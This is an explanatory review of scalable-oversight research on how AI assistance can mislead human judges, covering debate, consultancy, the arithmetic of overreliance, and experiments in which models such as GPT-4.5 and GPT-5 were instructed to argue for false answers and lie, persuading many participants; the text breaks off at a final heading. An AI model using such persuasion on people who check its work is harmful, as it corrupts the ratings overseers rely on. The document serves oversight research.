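# When AI Assistance Misleads Human Judges: Overreliance in Assisted-Judge Experiments and Its Meaning for Rating Research

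## What is an assisted-judge experiment, and when does a judge rely too much on AI?

In an assisted-judge experiment, a person called the judge gives the final answer to questions that are hard to settle alone, with help from an assistant that may be wrong. The assistant is usually a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it provides arguments, explanations or plain advice. The researchers know the correct answers but the judge does not, so the researchers can count how often the help led the judge toward or away from the correct answer. Some studies use a weaker AI model as the judge because it costs less than paying people.

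These experiments exist because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those scores, then use its predictions as the reward in further training. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training yields models that merely sound truthful. Fact-checking is already hard enough for this to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check sentences from Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. Showing raters the fact-checker's output is an obvious way to try to improve their ratings, but whether it works depends a good deal on what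 they do when the fact-checker is wrong.

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Ordinary users face a version of this problem too. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that models now give people arguments those people could not have produced, and that reading such an argument is not enough to know whether to accept it. Formal oversight methods are still used mostly in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production.

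### How researchers build the situation

The judge needs to be at a disadvantage, and researchers have arranged this in different ways. Michael and colleagues asked reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories but showed the judge only short quotations chosen by the arguing parties. Bowman and colleagues let people open a story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but gave them five minutes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so that the judges would lack knowledge of the subject. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models to judge a stronger one.

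The choice of handicap limits how widely a result applies. A judge who cannot see a text could often settle the matter if shown the right page, but one who knows no surgery might not recognise the right page even when looking at it.

Much of this work goes back to sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then use the model to do the task as well as they can, without the experts' help or written material, and the experts check the work only at the end. Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment, simplifying the design by using questions with known answers in place of the experts. People who chatted with an unreliable model scored higher than both the model alone and people working unaided. Tasks without an answer key need another way to check the work. In *Steering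 LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-experts steer a model as it drafted requirements for a website, and scored the drafts against checklists based on real sites.

In a debate, two sides argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debate for AI systems in 2018 because they expected refuting a lie to be easier than telling one that survives refutation. Results so far vary with the task.

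In consultancy, a single assistant argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent, and the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate and as a deliberate worst case of RLHF, with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer exactly half the time.

In open consultancy, the assistant argues for an answer it chose itself. The term comes from *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), where it refers to a model trained to pick whichever answer it can defend most convincingly. If true answers are easier to defend, that training pushes even an untrustworthy model toward the truth. If they are no easier to defend, a model trying to mislead could argue for the wrong answer every time, whereas assigning its side at random would limit this to half the time. Kenton and colleagues used the term more loosely, without the training. They kept only the consultancies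 in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. This version is much closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question.

### The arithmetic of assisted accuracy

Suppose the assistant is right on a share *q* of the items. Judges who use it answer correctly *r* of the time when it is right and *w* of the time when it is wrong. Their assisted accuracy is then

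*A* = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*

Researchers can compare this with two baselines. The unassisted baseline, *b*, is how accurate comparable judges are on the same items without the assistance under test. Researchers get it from a separate group of people, or from the same people's answers before they see any advice. The deference baseline is the accuracy a judge would get by always accepting the assistant's answer, which equals *q*.

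In an invented example, judges working alone are right 60% of the time, both on items the assistant will get right and on items it will get wrong (*b* = 0.60). With the assistant's help, they are right 85% of the time when it is right (*r* = 0.85) and 25% of the time when it is wrong (*w* = 0.25). Whether the help raises or lowers their overall accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right.

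| Share of items on which the assistant is right (*q*, also the deference baseline) | Assisted accuracy (*A*) | Change from the unassisted 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.58 | 0.60 | about 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | +0.19 |

The assistant does these judges more harm than good when *q* is below the break-even point, where *A* equals *b*. That point is (*b* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*), here 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58.

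In the row for 0.70, the average rises by seven points, but accuracy on the items where the assistant was wrong falls from 0.60 to 0.25. Judges get 75 of every 100 such items wrong, compared with 40 without help. The additional 35 errors are overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's wrong answer where one would otherwise have answered correctly. (Strictly, this is a net figure, since bad advice occasionally prompts someone to correct their own mistake.) A study that reports only how often people accepted false advice will overstate overreliance, sometimes badly, because it includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Appropriate reliance is following the assistant when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it needs both *r* and *w* to be high. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory of how a person should check a model's claims, with one limit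 on the chance of accepting a false claim and another on the chance of failing to accept a true one.

Judges beat the deference baseline only if they gain more items by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. At *q* = 0.70, the invented judges gain 7.5 items in a hundred and lose 10.5, so they score 0.67, while always accepting the advice would score 0.70. They beat both baselines only when *q* is between roughly 0.58 and 0.63.

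In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, people were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to a model that, asked directly, was right on 75% of the questions. The model helped them, but they would have done better still by accepting whatever it answered. The comparison can reverse with a different choice of items. Jain and colleagues selected 280 sentences on which their fact-checker had low confidence. Unassisted people were right on 71.3% of these and the fact-checker on 60.5%, so always deferring to it would have lowered accuracy. Matching the deference baseline also doesn't prove much, since a judge can match it exactly by accepting every answer without supervising the AI at all.

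### No benefit, harm on the misled items, net harm

In the invented numbers, judges' unaided accuracy is the same on items where the assistant is right and items where it is wrong. This is seldom true of real data, so researchers generally have to measure unaided accuracy on each kind of item separately. The overall change in accuracy is then *q* times the change on items where the assistant is right, plus (1 − *q*) times the change on items where it is wrong.

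In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model alone was right on 37.7% of these questions. With its help, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second change was not statistically significant. Weighted by the share of questions in each group (37.7% and 62.3%), these changes average 9.9 points, which matches the observed rise from 28.4% to 38.3%. The help therefore raised average accuracy with no sign of harm where the model was wrong, but it did little to help people catch the model's mistakes.

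Discussions of this research confuse three results, and the calculation shows why they should be kept separate. First, assistance can bring no benefit, meaning that assisted accuracy is about the same as the unassisted baseline. This can happen because judges ignored the assistant or because large gains and large losses cancelled out. In the invented example, accuracy on the misled items still drops by 35 points at the break-even point, so an unchanged average is not evidence that nobody was misled. Second, assistance can hurt only when it is wrong, while the average stays level or rises. Third, assistance can do net harm, meaning that overall accuracy falls below what judges would have achieved alone.

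If the goal is only to collect mostly correct answers, the items on which assistance misleads judges may not matter as long as average accuracy rises. They matter when the ratings are used to train a model, because the model learns from whatever the ratings reward. Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, and warned that training on such verdicts could amplify the consultant's errors.

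### An assistant that is wrong half the time, and one that is usually right

Many experiments in this field use an assistant that must argue for the wrong answer on half the items. A judge who always defers to it scores 50%, so a judge who does better must have gained something from the arguments. This design also produces plenty of wrong advice to study. By contrast, in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four questions each and the model's direct answer was wrong on exactly one of the four, which leaves 192 judgements for estimating *w* and 576 for estimating *r*.

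But when an assistant is usually right, as Recchia and colleagues told their participants it was, judges have a sensible reason to trust it on any given question, including the ones it gets wrong. A model that picks its own answer also tends to go wrong on difficult questions, whereas assigning answers by coin toss spreads the wrong ones over easy and hard questions alike. The open consultant that Kenton and colleagues studied, which picked its own answer, chose correctly on 88%, 84% or 71% of items, depending on the type of task. When it argued for a wrong answer, judges did worse than they did against a consultant assigned a wrong answer, and the researchers suspect that harder questions explain the gap. If so, part of the drop isn't overreliance, since judges would have struggled with those questions anyway. Researchers can separate overreliance from question difficulty only by testing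 unassisted judges on the same items.

The quality of the false arguments may also differ. Developers fine-tune models partly for honesty, which may make them poor advocates for an answer they would not have given. This problem does not arise when a model defends its own mistake. However, a skilled advocate who knows the truth can hide evidence that would show the answer is false, which an honestly mistaken one has no reason to do.

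Combining *q* = 0.90 with values of *r* and *w* measured using an assistant that was wrong half the time therefore does not give a reliable forecast. People's willingness to accept advice can change with the assistant's record, though perhaps less readily than one would hope. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people assistants that were right always, half the time or never. People learned to rely more on the accurate assistant than on the inaccurate one only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation.

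### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy alone can miss a change in what the judge believes. In another invented case, a bad argument raises a judge's confidence in the wrong answer from 55% to 95%. Accuracy stays the same because the judge is wrong both times, but the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer falls from 0.45 to 0.05. Calibration, the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right, gets worse.

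Some researchers build this into the scoring. Michael and colleagues had judges state probabilities and scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Under that rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. Ignoring the penalty, the score of the judge above would fall from −1.15 to −4.32. Jones and colleagues recorded an answer and a confidence rating before and after each conversation. They analysed separately whether the assistant had persuaded the person and how far the person's confidence had moved toward the assistant's position.

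The opposite can also happen, with accuracy falling sharply while confidence barely changes. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about short online videos. Some had an assistant that answered properly for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third without warning. Among those who had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%, which was 29 to 32 points lower than among people who had neither watched it nor had an assistant. Among those who had watched, the gap was 5 to 9 points. People chose whether to watch, so some of the difference between watchers and non-watchers may reflect how careful they already were. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 on a five-point scale whether people had a helpful assistant, a deceiving one or none. A developer who discarded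 the low-confidence answers would probably have kept most of the false ones.

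## Did one-turn and two-turn debate make non-experts less accurate?

Debate did not help human judges in two 2022 experiments that are often cited as evidence that it can make them worse. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges read one argument for each of two competing answers. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they also read a rebuttal of each argument. Paid human writers produced all the arguments, so the experiments tested the debate format, not an AI system. Accuracy was mostly a few points lower with the arguments than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant in the follow-up, where the researchers tested it.

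### Questions that take time, not expertise

Both studies took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories. Hired writers read each text and wrote questions with four possible answers (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, *QuALITY*, 2021). Five other people each had 40 seconds to search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. A question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong but readers with unlimited time agreed on the right answer. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard by this definition. On a fresh sample, the majority answer of three readers with unlimited time was correct for 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

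The judges in these experiments therefore lacked time rather than background knowledge. Most of them could probably have answered most of the questions by reading the story.

### One argument per side, ninety seconds

For the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the right answer and one wrong answer. The wrong answer had to be one that at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen, or that most of the unhurried readers had named the best distractor. Fourteen freelance writers then read the stories in full. For each question, a writer argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, in at most 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned a $0.10 bonus each time a judge chose a right answer they had argued for and $0.50 for a wrong one, so they had good reason to make their arguments for wrong answers convincing.

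One question was what showed that Si Pond, a space pilot, was humble. The correct answer is that he did not realise people would treat him as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the correct answer pointed out that Si had dreamed of such a place while alone in his spacecraft and was surprised when a woman there recognised him. The writer defending the wrong answer began with the gold watch and argued that people in Si's profession valued comfort and status, whereas he wanted only enough money to live on. Both writers quoted real lines from the story, and wanting little money is a kind of modesty. But the quotations for the wrong answer only show what Si wanted and don't describe any quaint behaviour at the banquet. A careful reader could notice that within ninety seconds,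 though perhaps not while also skimming a 5,000-word story.

The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned most of their pay from correct answers. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked. Then they had 90 seconds with one of three sets of material:

- the story alone
- the story with both sides' quotations
- the story with both sides' quotations and arguments

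Each judge rotated through these conditions but never saw the same question in more than one of them.

Judges were most accurate with the quotations and no arguments, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. This order was the same in all three groups of questions, which differed in how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Across the groups, accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, from 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments, and from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone.

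Whether this counts as help depends on the baseline. Accuracy with everything a debater provided, including the quotations, was 1.0 to 5.2 points higher than with the story alone, but 1.6 to 4.6 points lower than with the story and quotations. The second comparison measures the written arguments alone, which Parrish and colleagues wanted to study. They concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

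Many judges probably read the arguments only in part. The median time was 54 seconds with quotations and 57 seconds with quotations and arguments. Three seconds is not long enough to read two arguments of up to 500 characters each, though judges may have read the arguments and spent less time on the story. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 51 reported using the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them, but judges who reported reading the quotations did significantly better than those who did not.

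Judges also seem to have relied partly on superficial features of the arguments. They were 1.2 points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument supporting it, and 4.2 points more likely for each extra quotation. True and false arguments were about equally long, so length did not indicate which answer was correct.

### Adding rebuttals, and paying judges to abstain

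In the one-turn study, the two writers never responded to each other, so nobody told the judge, for instance, that the gold-watch quotations described no quaint behaviour. For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired ten freelancers to write rebuttals to the existing arguments. One dispute was over whether an alien ship meant to deliver its passengers to its master or to bounty hunters. In the rebuttal for the true answer, the writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In the rebuttal for the false answer, the writer accused the other side of deception for leaving out the ill intent of the ship's masters.

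The researchers also recruited more carefully. They hired 32 judges from 144 applicants on a freelancing site, preferring people such as teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They always had the story and the quotations, and on some questions they also had the written arguments. They answered each question twice, once at the opening-argument stage and again at the rebuttal stage.

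Judges answered on a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three steps on either side showed increasing confidence in the answer on that side. Their bonus depended on the position they chose. The researchers began with a "simple" payment scheme, meant to make abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than expected, so the researchers switched to an "encourage abstain" scheme, meant to raise that threshold to 75%.

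| Slider position | Bonus, simple scheme | Bonus, encourage-abstain scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, full confidence | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Right answer, moderate confidence | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Right answer, slight confidence | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Wrong answer, slight confidence | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Wrong answer, moderate confidence | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Wrong answer, full confidence | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

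Suppose a judge believes an answer is right with probability *p*. Under the simple scheme, moving the slider one step toward that answer earns 0.30*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) dollars on average, while abstaining always earns 0.15, so answering earns more when *p* is above about 0.57. Under the encourage-abstain scheme, one step earns 0.35*p* − 0.17(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns 0.20, so answering earns more only when *p* is above about 0.71. The researchers' thresholds are slightly higher because they compared strategies in steps of five percentage points.

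The last column of the next table leaves out abstentions. It divides the correct answers by all the answers judges gave.

| Scheme and stage | Written arguments | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, opening arguments | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Simple, rebuttals | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
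| | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Encourage abstain, opening arguments | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Encourage abstain, rebuttals | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who read arguments were 3.3 points less accurate when they answered, and adding rebuttals did not eliminate the gap. Under the encourage-abstain scheme, the gap almost disappeared.

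The accuracy gap disappeared only on the questions judges chose to answer. With arguments, they abstained more often and gave fewer correct answers. If every abstention were replaced by a coin toss, opening-stage accuracy under the encourage-abstain scheme would be 73.7% with arguments and 74.8% without, a gap of about one point, compared with 2.6 points under the simple scheme. So better pay for abstaining seems to have turned some potential errors into abstentions without making the arguments useful. That would still help a developer collecting ratings, who can set aside an abstention but usually won't recognise a wrong answer.

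The bonuses may not explain all of the improvement. By the time of the switch, the judges had had more practice, and the researchers had told them that abstaining was far better than being wrong and would not get them disqualified. In an earlier survey, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or because they thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct.

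Under the simple scheme, judges who read arguments were also confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often. This may be because a plausible false argument can give an undecided judge a reason to commit to an answer. In the opening stage, wrong answers rose by 3.3 points with arguments, while correct answers fell by 2.0 and abstentions by 1.2, so in net terms more than a third of the extra errors came from people who would otherwise have abstained. Under the encourage-abstain scheme, judges who read arguments were slightly less likely to be confidently wrong, and also slightly less likely to be confidently right.

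### No benefit, and perhaps a small loss

Parrish and colleagues found that the arguments, the stage of the debate and the payment scheme had no significant effect, alone or in combination, on the balance of correct and incorrect answers. When they analyzed the full confidence scale, only the payment scheme had a significant effect.

But a test this small could easily miss a real loss in accuracy. The statistics for the confidence ratings imply that only 13 judges were included in that analysis. Detecting a true gap of 3.3 points four times out of five would take roughly 2,300 answers in each condition, even if every answer were independent. The two-turn study is therefore consistent with no effect or with a loss of several points.

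The researchers themselves called the format "potentially harmful to human accuracy", particularly for judges with little incentive to abstain, which may be why the studies are cited as evidence of harm. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe them more accurately as short debates that failed to improve accuracy. In their own experiment, AI debates with three turns per side raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. "No benefit" best fits the one-turn and two-turn studies among the three results that a calculation of assisted accuracy distinguishes, though the studies don't rule out net harm.

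Neither study measured overreliance, because a judge who reads a case for each answer has no single recommendation to accept or reject. The results cannot show how someone who read only the argument about the gold watch would have answered.

### Why didn't the arguments help?

Time pressure probably doesn't explain why the arguments failed to improve accuracy. In pilot rounds for the one-turn study, judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and in the main experiment, judges who took longer were no more accurate. The two-turn study allowed five minutes, about four times as long as the typical judge in its pilot had needed for the opening arguments, and the arguments still didn't help. But the longer limit may have left less room for improvement, because judges with five minutes and the full story but no arguments were already right on about 81% of the questions they answered.

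The judges were not simply careless. The one-turn study included check questions that paired the wrong answer with an argument or quotations about something unrelated, and the median judge got 88.9% of them right. Practice raised accuracy by about four points between a judge's first and last ten questions, but it did so equally in all three conditions, so judges got better at the task without getting more out of the arguments.

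After the one-turn study, the researchers suspected that the arguments needed to answer each other. The two-turn study tested this idea directly, and the rebuttals were good enough to make the test fair. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of rebuttals for true answers and 85% of those for false answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. The researchers also rated how close each rebuttal came to the best case a writer could have made, and the averages were above 7 out of 10 on both sides. Yet the rebuttals did little to improve judges' accuracy. Under the encourage-abstain scheme, the share of correct answers rose between the two stages by 4.1 points for judges who read arguments and by 3.4 points for judges who did not.

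That result is evidence against a single written rebuttal, but not against longer exchanges, because these judges could not ask questions or keep a debate going until they were satisfied. Michael and colleagues later allowed both, with the story hidden from the judge, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

Ambiguous questions are a more promising explanation. Parrish and colleagues read a sample of the debates and noticed two kinds of question. In some, one answer was plainly false, and its defender had to quote out of context or lie. Others called for interpretation, such as describing a story's mood, and both answers could be defended to some extent. The researchers suspect that these questions made debate especially difficult on this dataset. The question about Si Pond's humility is arguably one of them.

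Evidence on whether the dataset's questions are ambiguous is mixed. Pang and colleagues had removed any question that most unhurried readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, and in their fresh sample, readers marked 98.5% of questions as clear and answerable. But in a random sample of 500 questions, 27.8% depended on symbolism or interpretation. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts, also corrected or deleted some QuALITY questions because of annotation errors. The two-turn study does not give separate results for the two kinds of question, so this explanation remains a guess. It also better explains why arguments would fail to help than why they would lower accuracy, since an ambiguous question is hard with or without them.

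The two-turn study had few judges, which is a good reason to doubt its exact figures. The small sample is a weaker reason to think the study missed a large benefit, because the 194 judges in the one-turn study also did slightly worse with arguments than with quotations alone.

### The same idea with AI-written arguments

Recchia and colleagues tried one-turn debate in a preliminary experiment, the first of their two studies. The 192 participants lacked knowledge of the subjects (law, medicine and Lojban), not just time. Half of them only chatted with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The other half first read an argument the model had written for each answer, then chatted with it.

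People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, and people who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%. The chat-only group did significantly worse than the model (*p* = 0.003), whereas the group that read arguments did not (*p* = 0.37). When the researchers compared the two groups' improvement directly, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.43), so these results don't show that the arguments helped.

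Reading both arguments did make people follow the model less. Each participant gave a probability for each answer before and after getting help. The odds people gave to the model's answer rose about fivefold on average in the chat-only group, but about threefold among people who had read both arguments. These people were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (*p* < 0.001), and the researchers saw no matching loss on the questions it got right. If the whole four-point difference between the groups came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, the gain on those questions would be about 16 points.

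This is the most encouraging result for short debates among these three experiments, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong. Across both groups, participants answered 72 of those 192 questions correctly, or 37.5%. Their unaided accuracy on all questions was 55%, so the model probably misled many of them, even though half read both arguments.

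Not all 72 successes involved resisting bad advice. In 20, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

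People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities than people who had only chatted. The researchers attribute this to the chat-only group trusting the model more, when the model was usually right.

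## How often does an assistant arguing for a wrong answer convince people?

People who ask a chatbot a question usually get a case for only one answer, unlike judges in short written debates, who read a case for each. When that case supports the wrong answer, people often accept it. Jones and colleagues measured how often in four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans filed in advance. As in consultancy, their assistants argued for assigned answers to reasoning questions. When the assigned answer was false, between 21% and 96% of people came to agree with it across the main comparisons. This share depended mostly on how sure people were beforehand and whether they had learned that the assistant had misled them before.

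### Five conversations with an adviser

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many of the questions have counterintuitive answers. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. Only 19% of students in a trial run got this right. Their average over all 30 questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

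Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and gave a revised answer and confidence rating. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted just over a minute.

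The assistant established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth and last conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the assistant's answer. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

| Last question and type of help | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Assistant right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 out of 4 | Right 0 out of 4 |
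|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question the person was unsure about, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| A question the person had right and was about 95% sure of, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| The same kind of question, bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| | No | 19% | – | 16% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The other rows come from a third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to groups. A bare hint was one line giving the assistant's answer without reasons. Overall, conversation persuaded 42% of people who had started out right and very confident, while the hint persuaded 17%.

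### Learning whom to trust

Seeing the correct answers made people warier of a bad assistant, but did not always stop them from following it. In the first experiment, an assistant that had made four errors in a row still persuaded 61% of the participants who saw the correct answers on the last question, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Participants who never saw the correct answers followed the assistant about 89% of the time, whatever its record. The third experiment also found no significant effect of the record without feedback. The rates were 48% for the consistently wrong assistant and 38% for the consistently right one, a difference too small to be significant in a sample of that size.

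People had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Participants in the second experiment also correctly estimated that the always-wrong assistant made more errors than the always-right one, but they didn't act on this. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer when they disagreed, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable in general.

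People relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and their reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed its errors. The researchers had expected them to begin cautiously and come to trust a good assistant. Raters judging questions without an answer key may never get the feedback that would make them more careful. Even people who did get feedback could not tell why the assistant had been wrong. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the model was following instructions to mislead.

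The experiments compared immediate, authoritative feedback with no feedback. Most real feedback falls between the two because it arrives late or comes from an unreliable source, and these results don't show how much of it people need.

### How the choice of questions raises the figures

The 61% and 89% depend partly on which questions the researchers selected. In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant's confidence was very low, averaging just over 20%. Someone that unsure might change their answer for no particular reason. The researchers estimated this chance as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's stated confidence, so someone guessing would switch half the time and someone certain would never switch. The estimate averages 40% for these questions. Compared with that, 61% is a fairly modest effect, while 89% is still a large one.

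The figures also include only conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the participant, which leaves more room for persuasion. In the third experiment, conversations on the first four questions moved participants' confidence 53 points toward the assistant's answer when they had disagreed with it, and 8 points away from it when they had agreed. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to argue for long.

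The third experiment avoids the problem of weak opinions, but it counted any change of mind as a success for the assistant, whatever the cause, because the last question was always one the participant had answered correctly. Some of the "confidently correct" participants had probably been lucky, since 45% of all answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The formula gives a chance switching rate of about 3% here, which may be too low for people so overconfident. No group answered the question a second time without advice, so the bare hint is the closest thing to a control. Conversation persuaded 25 percentage points more people than the hint did.

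### Switching answers is not the same as losing accuracy

A high rate of persuasion can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. In the first experiment, 79% of participants switched answers on the last question, but accuracy fell only from 51% to 47%. About half of them had started with the wrong answer, so the assistant argued for the right one to them. It persuaded 76% of this group and 82% of those who had started with the right answer, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The participants who gave up a correct answer had still relied on the assistant too much.

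In the third experiment, accuracy on the last question fell from 100% to 71% across all the groups, including those who saw only hints. The starting figure was 100% because the questions were chosen from those people had already answered correctly. The drop therefore doesn't measure net harm on reasoning questions in general, which these students would get right about half the time without assistance.

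### Human advisers, and whether truth is easier to argue for

In the fourth experiment, 263 US adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and saw the correct answer after each of five conversations. Overall, they chose the answer GPT-5 argued for 83% of the time and the answer a human adviser argued for 65% of the time. These rates include conversations in which the adviser and the person agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before people had seen whether their adviser was right, the rates were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for human advisers.

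A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively. This may be because the human advisers often undermined their own credibility. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". GPT-5 did so in about 5%.

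GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers but not the better adviser. On the last question, it persuaded 78% of people when its answer was true and 63% when it was false. For human advisers, the rates were 65% and 33%. If half of the people in each group began with the right answer, these rates imply that about 58% of those advised by GPT-5 ended up correct, compared with about 66% of those advised by a person. Both groups improved, but people with human advisers kept more of their correct answers.

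If truth were easier to argue for, people could partly rely on the better argument winning. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues examined the first and last conversations, where the truth of the assistant's answer did not depend on its record. Models persuaded 81% of the people they disagreed with when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Almost all of this advantage came from people who were confident to begin with. In the statistical model, the advantage was about one percentage point for someone 50% sure of their answer and about 17 points for someone 90% sure. The truth therefore had hardly any advantage when people were unsure, which is usually when they consult a chatbot.

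Some of the advantage also came from the model's concessions. In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the participant was right, nearly always when it had been defending a falsehood. Without these conversations, the overall advantage falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), although the link with confidence becomes slightly stronger. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, perhaps partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions. Still, it would be unwise to rely on newer models to concede when they are defending a falsehood.

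Human advisers were least persuasive when they defended a false answer they hadn't originally believed. When they argued against their own earlier answer, they persuaded 74% of people if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their earlier answer, the figures were closer, at 56% and 43%. The effects of truth and belief can't be separated this way for the language models, because the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked. A model that believed a wrong answer might defend it better than these models defended the wrong answers they were assigned.

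### Paid persuaders and paid judges

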